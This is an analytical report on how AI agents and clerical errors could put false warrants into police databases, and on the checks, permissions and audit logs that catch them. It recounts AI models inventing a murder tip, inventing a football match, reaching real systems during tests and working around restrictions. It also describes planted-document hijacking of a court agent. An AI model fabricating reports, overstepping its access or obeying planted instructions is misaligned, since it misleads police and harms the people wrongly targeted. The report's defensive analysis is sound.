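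This argument's main weakness is that officials may mistake a forged warrant for a clerical error. One could have been among the 16 warrants that agencies could not trace in OTA's 1979 sample, and nobody would have referred it to a prosecutor.

Motive probably explains why so few people are known to have altered records to get someone detained, more than either the controls or the failure to look for such cases. Fugitives will pay heavily to stay free, and a prisoner's friend may risk prison to get him out. Few people gain as much from having someone else locked up, and those who want to can lie to the police, as Lawson did. An officer can pull a driver over without altering any record. The history of deliberate tampering is therefore a poor guide to mistakes by automated systems, which can happen without a motive, as with the deletion of 112,697 people's records, which nobody at the Home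 Office wanted.

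## What AI agents can reach in police systems, and how they might cause harm

Unlike the Home Office code that deleted the wrong police records, an AI agent can do many jobs, so the harm it could cause depends on what police connect it to. The argument that agents could cause wrongful detentions on a large scale depends on the assumptions that police are giving them access, that an agent could enter false information, and that its speed would make it more dangerous than a corrupt clerk. All three assumptions are open to challenge, and there is least evidence about access.

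### Products that search, summarise and draft

Most of the AI that American police now buy reads records or drafts text from them. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes the main products on sale in 2026. Mark43, whose cloud software serves more than 300 public safety agencies, offers two AI tools. ReportAI helps officers draft reports from dispatch records and body camera footage, and BriefAI summarises cases for investigators and supervisors. The company said dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating them. Axon, a large supplier of body cameras, also sells a feature that drafts reports from their recordings.

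Flock's cameras store number plates and vehicle details in databases that police can search. Stateline lists Flock and Truleo among the major suppliers of tools that search body camera footage, review case files or pick out possible suspects by their faces. Arkansas officials are developing a cloud platform, the Arkansas Criminal Intelligence Network, to connect data from police agencies across the state and support AI analysis of it.

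| Task | Who offers it | How it could contribute to a wrongful detention |
|---|---|---|
| Searching plates, footage and case files | Flock, Truleo and others | It points to the wrong car or person |
| Summarising cases | Mark43 (BriefAI) | It misstates a fact that an investigator relies on |
| Drafting reports | Mark43 (ReportAI), Axon | It puts a false statement in a report that supports a warrant |
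| Analysing many agencies' data together | Arkansas (planned) | It combines the records of two people |
| Entering or changing warrants and identity files | None that Stateline describes | It creates the false record itself |

The last row does not rule out an agent that can edit warrants, because Stateline surveyed the market and did not inspect any agency's access rights. Some of the platforms already pull data from sensitive police databases. A county could also connect a general-purpose agent to its own warrant system without any supplier announcing it.

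Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects AI to play a much larger part in investigations. He warns of "agentic policing", in which police would put camera footage and other data into one system and ask it for the most likely suspect. Detectives would then have to check an answer they had not worked out themselves. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he told Stateline. Face searches already come close to this. Software gave Florida police the name of Robert Dillon, and they then found a witness who also identified him.

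For now, this is a forecast. Ferguson also discussed it on a podcast episode, Center for Humane Technology's *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026). A clarification to the episode states that he was describing a tool police may use in the future, not one in use today. A correction on the same page puts the number of AI systems in use by law enforcement at 238, but that total does not show how many can change a record.

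The suppliers reply that officers remain responsible for checking and approving whatever the AI produces. Mark43 lets each agency choose which features to switch on and who can use them, and it logs AI-assisted activity. Zach Barden, its lead product manager for AI, told Stateline that "AI should increase accountability, not reduce it." Relying on officers' checks is reasonable for report drafting, because an officer who was at the scene can compare the draft with what they remember. It is less reasonable for summaries, because an investigator usually asks for a summary to avoid reading the whole file, but would need to check the file to find a mistake.

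### How a draft can become a warrant

An AI tool can affect what goes into a warrant database without having access to it. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. It influences whether a judge finds probable cause and whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. If a drafting tool transcribed a name incorrectly and the officer did not notice, a judge could sign a warrant for the wrong person. The clerk would then enter that warrant correctly, as happened with the warrant for Maria Elena Hernandez.

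California and Utah recently passed laws that require police to disclose when they have used generative AI in a report, and that add safeguards on accuracy and oversight. Disclosure would give a defence lawyer a reason to ask for the recording, though a judge could not tell from disclosure alone which sentence was wrong.

Agents might also reach more than the products police have bought would suggest, because they have got into systems that nobody meant them to enter. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that this had happened during cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further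 cases, some of them on websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. In one, a Claude model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length. That was unauthorised reading, and a warrant system should be much harder to get into than a public dashboard.

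### Four routes to a false entry

Suppose an agent does have write access to a warrant system. A false entry could come about in four ways:

- Misuse: someone with permission to use the agent tells it to enter something false.
- Hijacking: an outsider places text in material the agent processes, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its operator.
- Honest error: nobody wanted a false entry, and the agent broke no instruction, but it got something wrong.
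- Misconduct: nobody wanted a false entry, and the agent made it against its instructions.

If a person wanted the false entry, it was misuse if that person had authority over the agent and hijacking if they didn't. If no person wanted it, it was misconduct if the agent broke an instruction and error if it didn't. The remedy depends on the category. Stricter instructions won't stop a dishonest officer, because the officer writes them. If the problem is a model that ignores its instructions, a background check on the officer won't help.

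The case of Lamar Roman, the Florida deputy accused of putting a woman's plate on an alert list, did not involve an agent. If he had told an agent to add the plate, that would have been misuse, and the camera would still have flagged her car. An insider targeting one person therefore gains very little from an agent. The former Costa Mesa officer accused of 13 improper queries, who pleaded guilty in April according to Stateline, could easily type that many himself. An agent would be more useful to an insider who wanted to make hundreds of false entries, but no known case involves such a plan.

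Hijacking is most easily confused with ordinary lying. Suppose a court uses an agent to update warrants from the letters and forms it receives. A man who sends in a false address for his neighbour, which the agent then records, has deceived the agent much as he might have deceived a clerk. It becomes hijacking if his letter causes the agent to change a record that no official had asked it to change, whereas a clerk who read the same letter would just find it odd. Police and courts are unusually exposed to this risk because they have to accept documents from suspects, defendants and angry relatives. But hijacking can alter a record only if the agent that reads outsiders' documents is also allowed to make changes, and an agency can separate those two jobs.

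### A football match that never took place

A British police force has already relied on a mistake by an AI tool. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham agreed to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had warned of serious disorder and cited alleged violence by the club's supporters at earlier matches. One of those matches, a game against West Ham United, was the AI tool's mistake and had never taken place, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

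The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that one person had made the mistake with a single Google search. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reported that he apologised in January 2026 and said the fictitious match "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", a general-purpose AI assistant. The force suspended its use of Copilot, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

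This was an error, since nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone wanted a false match in the file, that an outsider had planted it or that Copilot had broken an instruction. Police officers, not Copilot, sent the information to the safety group, and they had not checked whether the match had taken place.

The official inspection of the force suggests that the false information was only part of the cause of the ban, although the OECD's summary treats it as the cause. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, had influenced the force's recommendation (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). The force might well have recommended the ban even without the invented match.

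The error led to no arrests, and it was unusually easy to check because professional football clubs' fixtures are public. An invented detail about a private citizen, such as a missed court date, would be harder to disprove, and the person best placed to disprove it would be the one detained.

Errors by agents also have to be compared with errors by clerks, who leave many stale warrants in the files. In the imaginary county with 10,000 warrants, 500 are stale. If an agent cancelled 450 of those and created 20 false records, the county would have 70 bad records instead of 500, and fewer people would probably be jailed by mistake. But the 20 new victims might be people who had never had a warrant, whereas everyone named on a stale warrant was once wanted. A county could reasonably accept this exchange, but it would first need to measure how many stale warrants the agent cancels and how many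 false records it creates.

### An invented murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a tip form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the model as part of the company's small, fast class.

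At 11:27 p.m. the model filled in the form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny notes that the page gave no description of the killer. The message asked police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

The Anthropic model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Whoever wrote the instructions apparently had not thought of police tip forms.

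The website flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide detectives. Officials did not explain why, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the filter would catch another one. The tip named no suspect and gave no way to reach the witness, so if a detective had read it, it would probably have wasted some of the detective's time without leading to an arrest.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department says Anthropic told it on 7 October, while the company's report gives the date as 8 October and adds that it did so as soon as its technical review was complete. The police had not known about the tip until then. They searched the site's records and found it, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter had kept the tip from detectives but had not alerted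 anyone to where it came from.

The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It saw no sign that anyone had breached its systems, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present made-up information as a witness's account.

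Anthropic described the real-world impact of every case in its report as minimal. It wrote that the model appeared to have "only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but added that further analysis might change its view. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it had built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

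Honest error fits best of the four routes. Nobody had asked for a false tip, no report mentions a hijacking, and the instructions allowed the model to submit forms. The model probably treated a real police form as a place for sample text. Calling the error honest is a little generous, because the message claimed that a nonexistent witness had seen something. A false murder tip also arguably counts as "destructive", which would make this misconduct. Anthropic benefits from the milder reading and holds the full record of the test, though its report does list the tip as a form that Claude should not have submitted.

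The case is weak evidence about warrants, because anyone with a web browser can send a tip to that site, and a detective has to act on the tip before it can hurt anybody. But it shows how a false statement can reach the police without any motive behind it, and that can happen through a database as well as a form.

### Agents that act against their instructions

In a better example of misconduct from the same Anthropic report, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to Fortune. Anthropic has not named the site. It describes most of the behaviour in the report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In a sheriff's office, an agent with this habit might update a warrant even though it could not find the required court order.

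An agent that set out to get someone arrested would be a very different case. Evidence for such behaviour comes mainly from simulations, in which researchers give a model a role, some tools and a reason to misbehave. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to take harmful actions, though it had seen no evidence of this in real use. In later case studies, it examined agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. These case studies were meant to give developers specific failures to measure and guard against, and they do not estimate how often an agent in a real office would do the same.

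One set of these simulations, unusually relevant to wrongful detention, tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. This is the model that later sent the Philadelphia tip. The tests gave no usable answer, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative of a real situation. The company therefore chose not to report the full results, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI.

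Anthropic argues that the known real incidents were much narrower than the simulated ones. It reviewed the cybersecurity incidents and found that the models had kept working on their assigned exercises throughout. None had coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence, and some had tried to stop the task. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A clerical agent in a courthouse would have no such orders. However, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real. An agent may therefore continue a harmful task despite signs that real people will suffer.

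On this evidence, an agent seems more likely to cause a wrongful detention by doing its task badly than by deliberately trying to get someone jailed, though the difference matters little to a person arrested because of the record.

### Speed and scale

A corrupt clerk has to invent and type each false record, and risks being seen doing it. If a clerk can make 50 false entries in a day and an agent can make 50 in a minute, the agent can make 3,000 in an hour. These rates are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. An agent also works at night, and a county can run several copies of it at once.

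Even rare failures add up when an agent processes records quickly. Axios reported that Anthropic's July review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, and ABC News reported that the review found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 tests. One serious mistake in 47,000 entries would be a very good record for a clerk, but an agent with the same rate would make about 21 such mistakes in a million entries. The rate from the review can't be applied to warrants, because the tests involved attacks on computers and most of them may have offered no chance of reaching a real system.

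An obvious defence is a rate limit, which caps the number of changes one account can make in a given time. With a limit of 100 changes a day, the agent in this example could make only twice as many false entries as the clerk. A limit cannot prevent the first false record, but it removes most of the agent's advantage in speed. It can also delay legitimate work, such as a court cancelling thousands of old warrants in one afternoon. A court could avoid this by allowing batches above the limit when a person approves them. There seems to be no public account of how many police and court systems have such limits.

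Bulk changes also attract attention locally. Officers in a county that normally enters 20 warrants a day would notice 3,000 new ones, because they would suddenly have many more drivers to arrest. The same entries would barely show in national figures, since 3,000 is about 0.03 per cent of the 10.8 million transactions that the NCIC handles each day. Anyone monitoring for unusual numbers therefore has to compare each agency's entries with its own past numbers.

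People have a mixed record of noticing problems in police databases. Staff at Britain's fingerprint and DNA databases helped to expose the mass deletion on the Police National Computer within two days. But in Mobile, Alabama, hundreds of wanted people were still listed as 7 feet 11 inches tall when the FBI's auditors arrived.

A fault can do more harm unnoticed when it affects many agencies at once. Suppose a supplier gave 300 agencies an agent that could enter warrants, and a fault in it produced two false records a week at each. No agency would see a spike, and each could blame a careless clerk, but together they would accumulate about 31,000 false records in a year. A corrupt clerk could not do this, because a clerk works for one agency. The supplier could detect the pattern by comparing its customers' logs, so it has a responsibility that no single police force can take on. This example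 is hypothetical, as Stateline does not describe any product that enters warrants.

An agent's speed also matters less than these totals suggest, because it can enter false records much faster than police can arrest people. Each detention still requires an officer to meet the person, search the name and act on the hit, and most of an agent's 3,000 random victims might not meet an officer that year. A corrupt clerk with one enemy may know that person's address, car and working hours, and can expect the false warrant to be used. The clerk is therefore probably the greater danger to a single chosen target, but an agent becomes more dangerous when its false records are numerous and stay in the system long enough for officers to find them during ordinary traffic stops.

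No case of an AI agent entering a false warrant seems to have been publicly documented. This is little evidence that such agents would be safe, because it is unclear whether any has been able to enter warrants. An agent may also have entered a false warrant that the agency attributed to human error, just as West Midlands Police first blamed a Google search for its reference to a football match that never happened.

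## Checks that can stop a false record before an arrest

If an AI agent did put a false warrant into a police system, several clerks, computers and officers would have a chance to notice before anyone went to jail. The July 2026 edition of the FBI's manual for NCIC users sets the rules for most of these checks. Three imaginary people show what each check can catch:

- Ann had a genuine warrant, but a judge withdrew it in March and nobody cancelled the record, which is now stale.
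- Ben has the same name as a wanted man, and a clerk put Ben's birth date in that man's record, so it is misattributed.
- Carl has a record for a warrant that no judge ever issued, so it is fabricated.

### Checks at entry

The *Wanted Person File* requires the entering agency to have the warrant on file, electronically or on paper, before it creates a wanted-person record. A clerk who follows this rule will not enter Carl's record, because there is no warrant. But the FBI does not receive the warrant, so the rule works only if the agency follows it carefully. The rule does not protect Ann, whose warrant was valid when the record was created. It protects Ben if the clerk reads the birth date on the warrant, but not if the warrant itself names the wrong person, as Maria Elena Hernandez's did.

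A second person must then double-check the record. The manual's *Introduction* requires this person to compare it with the investigative report and make sure that someone has made all the available cross-checks, such as checking a stolen car's number plate against its identification number. This is the best early chance to catch a mistake like Ben's, because a fresh reader may see that the birth dates differ. However, the rule does not require this check to happen before the record is entered. The agency must enter a warrant immediately, and at most three days after receiving it, so officers may be able to find a record before anyone has double-checked it.

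Many agencies keep their warrants in an electronic system. The FBI treats the information in that system as the source document, even if a clerk scanned a paper warrant and then destroyed it. A tested automatic transfer from the agency's system to the NCIC can also count as the second-party check. The agency must first compare the two databases record by record and field by field, then repeat the comparison at least once a year and after any upgrade.

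This is a reasonable way to prevent copying errors, since computers copy birth dates more reliably than clerks. But it shows only that two databases agree. If Carl's record is already in the agency's system, an accurate transfer will put it in the NCIC too. As a partial safeguard, the FBI requires the agency to also compare the record with any court, driver or fingerprint databases that its system used to fill it in.

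The NCIC's computers also test each field automatically for impossible values. They reject a warrant dated tomorrow, for example, but they accepted the made-up heights and weights in Mobile, Alabama. The records of Ann, Ben and Carl contain no impossible values, so they would pass these tests. If a record includes an incorrect FBI number (the number of a person's criminal history file), the FBI asks the agency to correct it. FBI staff also check some records periodically and report errors to the state agency.

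### Validation

Each month, the NCIC selects records that are 60 to 90 days old for validation, and it selects them again once a year after that. The agency that entered a record must compare it with its supporting documents and consult the court, the prosecutor, the victim or another suitable source. Warrant records have no expiry date, but the NCIC removes any record whose agency does not respond in time.

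But validation is slow. A warrant entered on 1 October comes up for review in early January, and the agency has until the first Sunday in March to finish, when the record will be five months old. If Ann's record went through that first review before the judge withdrew her warrant in March, its next review would be the following January. If withdrawals are spread evenly over the year, a record that nobody cancels will wait about six months on average for its next review.

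Stolen-car records may be checked even less often, because a state can ask to validate each one only once, when it is 60 to 90 days old. If an owner in such a state finds the car in the fourth month and forgets to tell the police, no later review will catch the outdated record.

Validation should expose Carl's record as false if somebody contacts the court. An agency with an electronic warrant system may use it to check whether a warrant is active, if the agency also synchronises its files with the appropriate sources and investigates any record missing from one of them. If the court's database is one of those sources, Carl's record will show up as missing from it.

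Some states have dropped periodic validation for warrants that they do not send to the NCIC. In Colorado, courts enter and remove these warrants through an automatic exchange with the police. The National Center for State Courts argues that such an exchange also makes hit confirmation unnecessary, because any warrant still in the system must be valid. The argument is strong when the problem is stale records. Ann's record would disappear when the judge withdrew the warrant, and an exchange like this would probably have spared Bennie Dean Herring his arrest in Alabama. But the argument assumes that the exchange works, and it may not, as Alameda County's experience with its new court software shows. If a state drops both validation and confirmation, a fault in the exchange could go unnoticed until people complain about their arrests.

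### Hit confirmation

An agency that confirms a hit must also say whether it will collect the prisoner. It has 10 minutes to answer if the hit is the only reason for holding the person, and generally an hour if the police are holding them on local charges.

The agency can answer yes, no or that it needs a stated amount of extra time, so a driver may wait well over 10 minutes. If it doesn't answer, the officer's agency sends a second request and copies the officials who oversee access to the system in both states. The official responsible for the agency that didn't answer must then take action that includes cancelling the record. A third request also goes to the FBI. None of these steps sets a time by which the officer must let the driver go.

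Confirmation exposed the error in Herring's case only because the clerk looked for the paper warrant. The FBI now allows agencies to confirm hits from electronic documents if they have the controls their state requires. If Dale County had kept no paper warrants, the clerk might have rechecked the same computer entry and missed the error.

Confirmation will clear Ann if the clerk consults the court's current file, and Carl if the clerk looks for the warrant outside the system that contains the false record. Whether it clears Ben depends on how much of the record is wrong. If it still gives the real suspect's height and tattoos, a careful officer and clerk will see that Ben is someone else. The record in Reginald Smith's case allegedly gained so many of his own details that comparing him with it would have seemed to confirm that he was the wanted man.

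### At the roadside and in the jail

The officer can also compare the driver with the description in the record, and with a photograph if there is one. This takes seconds and could have helped Jose Ventura, who was seven inches shorter than the man on the warrant. It cannot help Ann, because the record describes her correctly, or Carl, if the false record describes him. If the record is for a stolen car, the officer can compare the make and colour, which would have cleared Denise Green.

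Fingerprints are more reliable than descriptions, but police usually take them after the arrest, when they can only shorten a wrongful detention. They work best when the warrant record includes the wanted person's FBI number, which the FBI asks agencies to add when possible. The FBI then notes in that person's criminal history that they are wanted and tells the agency if matching prints arrive later. If nobody has attached Ben's own number to the record, his prints will not match the wanted man's. The jail staff can then catch the mistake if they notice the result, which the police failed to do with Kelvin Gant.

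### Why a check needs a separate source

| Check | What it compares | Ann (stale) | Ben (misattributed) | Carl (fabricated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | Proposed entry with the warrant on file | No, it was valid at entry | Yes, if the warrant itself is right | Yes, if someone looks for the warrant |
| Second person | Record with the warrant or police report | No, it was valid at entry | Yes, if the document is right | Yes, if the document is separate |
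| Automatic tests | Each field with permitted values | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Validation | Record with the agency's file and another source | Yes, but perhaps a year late | Sometimes | Yes, if the court is consulted |
| Hit confirmation | Record with the agency's file, and person with record | Yes, if the file is current | Yes, if the descriptions differ | Yes, if the file is separate |
| Description or photo | Person with record | No | Yes, if the two men look different | No |
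| Fingerprints at booking | Prints with the criminal history file | No | Yes, if the wanted man's prints are linked to the record | No |

A check helps only if it uses a source that the same fault could not have changed. The DNA test that cleared William Woods was such a check. For a warrant, the best separate source is usually the court's own file. But if the same agent maintains both the court's file and the sheriff's, one fault could change both, even though the files belong to different offices.

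Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of false records. If their errors are independent, one false record in 1,000 will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three rely on the same file, they will tend to miss the same records, and up to 100 in 1,000 could get through. A fourth check of that file may help very little, but calling the court about each record could catch most of the 100.

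An agency can't always check a warrant by calling the court, because most courts close at night and the agency has only 10 minutes to answer an urgent request. A court could instead publish its current warrants in a database that the police and their AI agents can read but not change.

### Warrants signed by the court

A digital signature would let every police system check that a warrant came from a court. The court's computer calculates the signature from the text of the warrant, using a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the court signed exactly that text, and the check fails if even one digit of the birth date has been changed.

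If the NCIC accepted only signed warrants, it would reject Carl's record, unless the fault was in the court's own signing system. It would also reject Ben's if the warrant the judge signed had the right birth date. Ann's warrant would still have a valid signature after the judge withdrew it, so courts would also have to publish a list of withdrawn warrants for police systems to check at every hit.

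The main cost is equipping the courts. In a 2011 survey, courts could send warrants electronically to the NCIC in only nine of the 45 states that answered in full, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Warrant and Disposition Management* (2012). Many courts have surely modernised since then, but money and staff are probably still short. In the same survey, 87 per cent of states cited staffing as an obstacle to reporting warrants, and 80 per cent cited budgets.

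Courts would also need a backup for when the signing system fails, because a judge must still be able to issue a warrant for a dangerous suspect. Temporary wants would need an exemption, since they are not based on a warrant.

### Human approval of an agent's entries

A simpler rule is that an agent may propose a record but a person must approve it. This works only if the person checks the record carefully, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

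The doctors in this experiment were looking at the image itself, and they were shown many wrong suggestions. A clerk would see far fewer. If a county enters 20 warrants a day and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the clerk will see a false record about once every 50 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

The approval would be more useful if clerks had to type the name, birth date and case number from the court's document before seeing the agent's version. Software could then compare the two. However, this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

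Approval also delays real warrants, which can put officers at risk. If an officer stops a man wanted for a shooting before the system shows the warrant and the warning that he is armed, the officer may approach the car less carefully and then let him drive away. No published estimate seems to exist of how often such delays lead to injuries. An extra hour is short compared with the three days the FBI already allows, and an agency could review warrants for violent crimes first. Mistaken stops are also dangerous, as in Denise Green's case.

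### Separate permissions and limits on bulk changes

An agency can give an agent an account that lets it draft records but not enter, change or cancel them. The database enforces this limit even if the agent ignores its instructions, as Anthropic's models sometimes did.

Under this arrangement, a person with permission to enter records has to be on duty whenever a warrant arrives. That is easy for a large city but expensive for a sheriff's office with one clerk on the night shift. A small office could share a clerk with its neighbours, though that clerk would know less about local cases.

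A limit on the number of changes per day would contain a sudden fault, but no sensible limit would be low enough to stop a slow one that creates two false records a week at each agency. Agencies would also benefit from separate limits for entries and cancellations, which would reduce the main drawback of limits, the delay to legitimate batches. A court clearing thousands of old warrants needs to cancel many records quickly, but it has no reason to create thousands of new ones on the same day.

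### Automatic expiry

An expiry date would remove a false record even if every other check had missed it. The NCIC already comes close to this for warrants, because it deletes records that agencies do not validate. But an agency can certify a long list of records without looking closely at each one. Under a stricter rule, a warrant would lapse unless the court itself renewed it.

Expiry would make more difference in state databases, which often have no periodic validation. These databases held 7.8 million warrants in 2014. If a court clerk needed five minutes to renew each one, renewing them all every year would take 650,000 hours, the work of about 325 full-time clerks. The country as a whole could afford that, but the work would fall unevenly on thousands of courts, and some would miss deadlines.

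If someone misses a deadline, police could let a murder suspect go after a traffic stop. States could reduce this risk by letting warrants for unpaid fines and other minor matters expire after a year or two, while keeping warrants for violent crimes active much longer. This would protect Ann and Carl only if their records were for minor offences.

### The FBI's access rules

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) covers everyone who handles criminal justice data from its systems. It requires multi-factor authentication for both ordinary and administrator accounts, so users must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a physical key. This became mandatory on 1 October 2024, according to Mondaq's *FBI Has Updated the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy*. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen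 password much less useful, but it does not test whether an entry is true, so an agent with a proper login can still enter the wrong birth date.

Several of the policy's rules apply to software as well as people. Users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", may have only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Agencies must decide which types of account they allow, review accounts at least once a year, and divide duties so that one person cannot easily abuse the system alone. The policy mentions service accounts, which programs use. An AI agent would probably have one of these or work through an employee's account.

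The rules on disabling accounts fit agents less well. An agency must disable the accounts of "individuals" within 30 minutes of discovering that they directly threaten the data. Read literally, this does not cover an agent with its own account. The agent would come under the general rule for accounts that violate the agency's policy, which allows a week. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in that time, so an agency would be wise to apply the 30-minute limit to agents too.

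The FBI released version 6.1 of the policy in June 2026, and two states describe it differently. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *News Updates* reports stronger requirements for multi-factor authentication and administrator accounts. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) shows no such change, and it is probably the better guide because it quotes the amended wording item by item. It lists passwords, encryption and spam among the training topics for ordinary users, but not how to review a machine's proposed entries.

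Agencies may also be following an older version of the CJIS Security Policy. The Texas Department of Public Safety's undated page *CJIS Policy & Documents* lists version 5.9.5, from July 2024, as the one used for all audits in the state.

### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database.

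The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended *Article 113* gives the same date for the category that includes remote biometric identification.

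The Act also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes are the most likely to get someone detained.

Where the rule applies, it will help most if the two people work separately. Suppose each wrongly accepts 30 per cent of lookalikes. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent of lookalikes will get past both. If the second person knows the first person's answer, as in Brandon Mayfield's case, or the same blurred picture misleads them both, the figure could be close to 30 per cent.

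## Audit trails and how false records are found

If a false record gets past every check, someone has to find it later and trace its source. Investigators usually do this with a transaction log, which shows who searched, entered, changed or cancelled which record, and when. The FBI's notice of May 2026 describes an unusually full log for the NCIC. It covers every transaction that enters, updates, searches, clears or cancels a record, as well as messages the system rejected. The FBI now keeps this log for the life of the system, though it kept entries from before 1990 for only ten years. It does not log the search terms from gun background checks.

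Suppose police arrest the imaginary Carl on a warrant that no judge issued. The FBI's log should show when the warrant record arrived and which agency sent it, even if it arrived 15 years ago. Investigators will probably need that agency's own log to learn who or what created the record.

The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024) sets the minimum for local logs. Agencies must log every attempt, successful or not, to create, change or delete a file or other resource, and every attempt to alter or destroy the log itself. Each entry must show what happened, when and where it happened, the result, and who or what was involved. Staff must review the logs weekly for unusual activity. California's summary of the June 2026 revision lists no changes to these rules.

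But agencies have to keep local logs for only one year. The same policy requires them to keep training records for three years, to match the audit cycle. If police arrest Carl two years after the false entry, the agency may already have deleted the log that would explain it.

### Telling an agent's work from an officer's

A log shows which account made a change, but not necessarily which person or program was using it. Matthew Binford, an Indianapolis officer, allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice. The log would have identified the colleague. If an AI agent works through an officer's account, its entries will look like the officer's.

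Giving the agent its own account partly solves this problem. The FBI's policy allows a log to identify a process instead of a user, so the agent can appear under its own name. The log would then show that the agent made the entry, but not who told it to. For searches of criminal histories, the FBI already requires the log to identify both the operator who ran the search and the person who requested it. Agencies could apply the same rule to warrants, with the agent as operator and the officer as requester.

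A useful log entry for an agent would also include:

- the agent, including the version of the model and its settings;
- the instruction it received, and from whom;
- the person who approved the entry, and when;
- the source document, such as the warrant or letter it worked from.

With these details, an investigator could usually tell which of the four routes led to a false entry. In a case of misuse, someone told the agent to enter something false. In a hijacking, the officer's instruction is innocent, but a document the agent read contains a command. If the instruction and the warrant are both correct but the entry has the wrong birth date, the agent made an honest error. It is misconduct if the agent entered a warrant after being told only to read the file.

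The software that runs the agent should write this log, because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. The agency would also have to store most of the details itself. According to the *Introduction* to the NCIC manual, the header that accompanies each message into the FBI's log has at most 19 characters, four of them for routing. The rest might fit a code identifying the agent, but not its instructions.

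Fuller logs would be worse for privacy, since they would contain more information about suspects, witnesses and victims. The FBI's policy requires agencies to keep personal information in logs to the minimum necessary.

### What the law requires agencies to record

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, requires police and other criminal justice authorities to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data in automated systems. Under Article 25, logs of consultation and disclosure must also be enough to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, the person responsible, but this requirement does not cover alterations. For wrongful detention, who changed a record and why matters more than who looked at it, but the lawmakers were presumably thinking of officers who look people up without a good reason.

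The California and Utah laws on AI-written police reports require more than disclosure. California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires such a report to identify every AI program used and to carry the officer's signature. Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The California State Senate adds that they must keep the first draft for as long as the final report and identify any footage used to produce the report. If an AI tool misheard a name, a defence lawyer could compare the draft, the final report and the recording to find where the mistake began.

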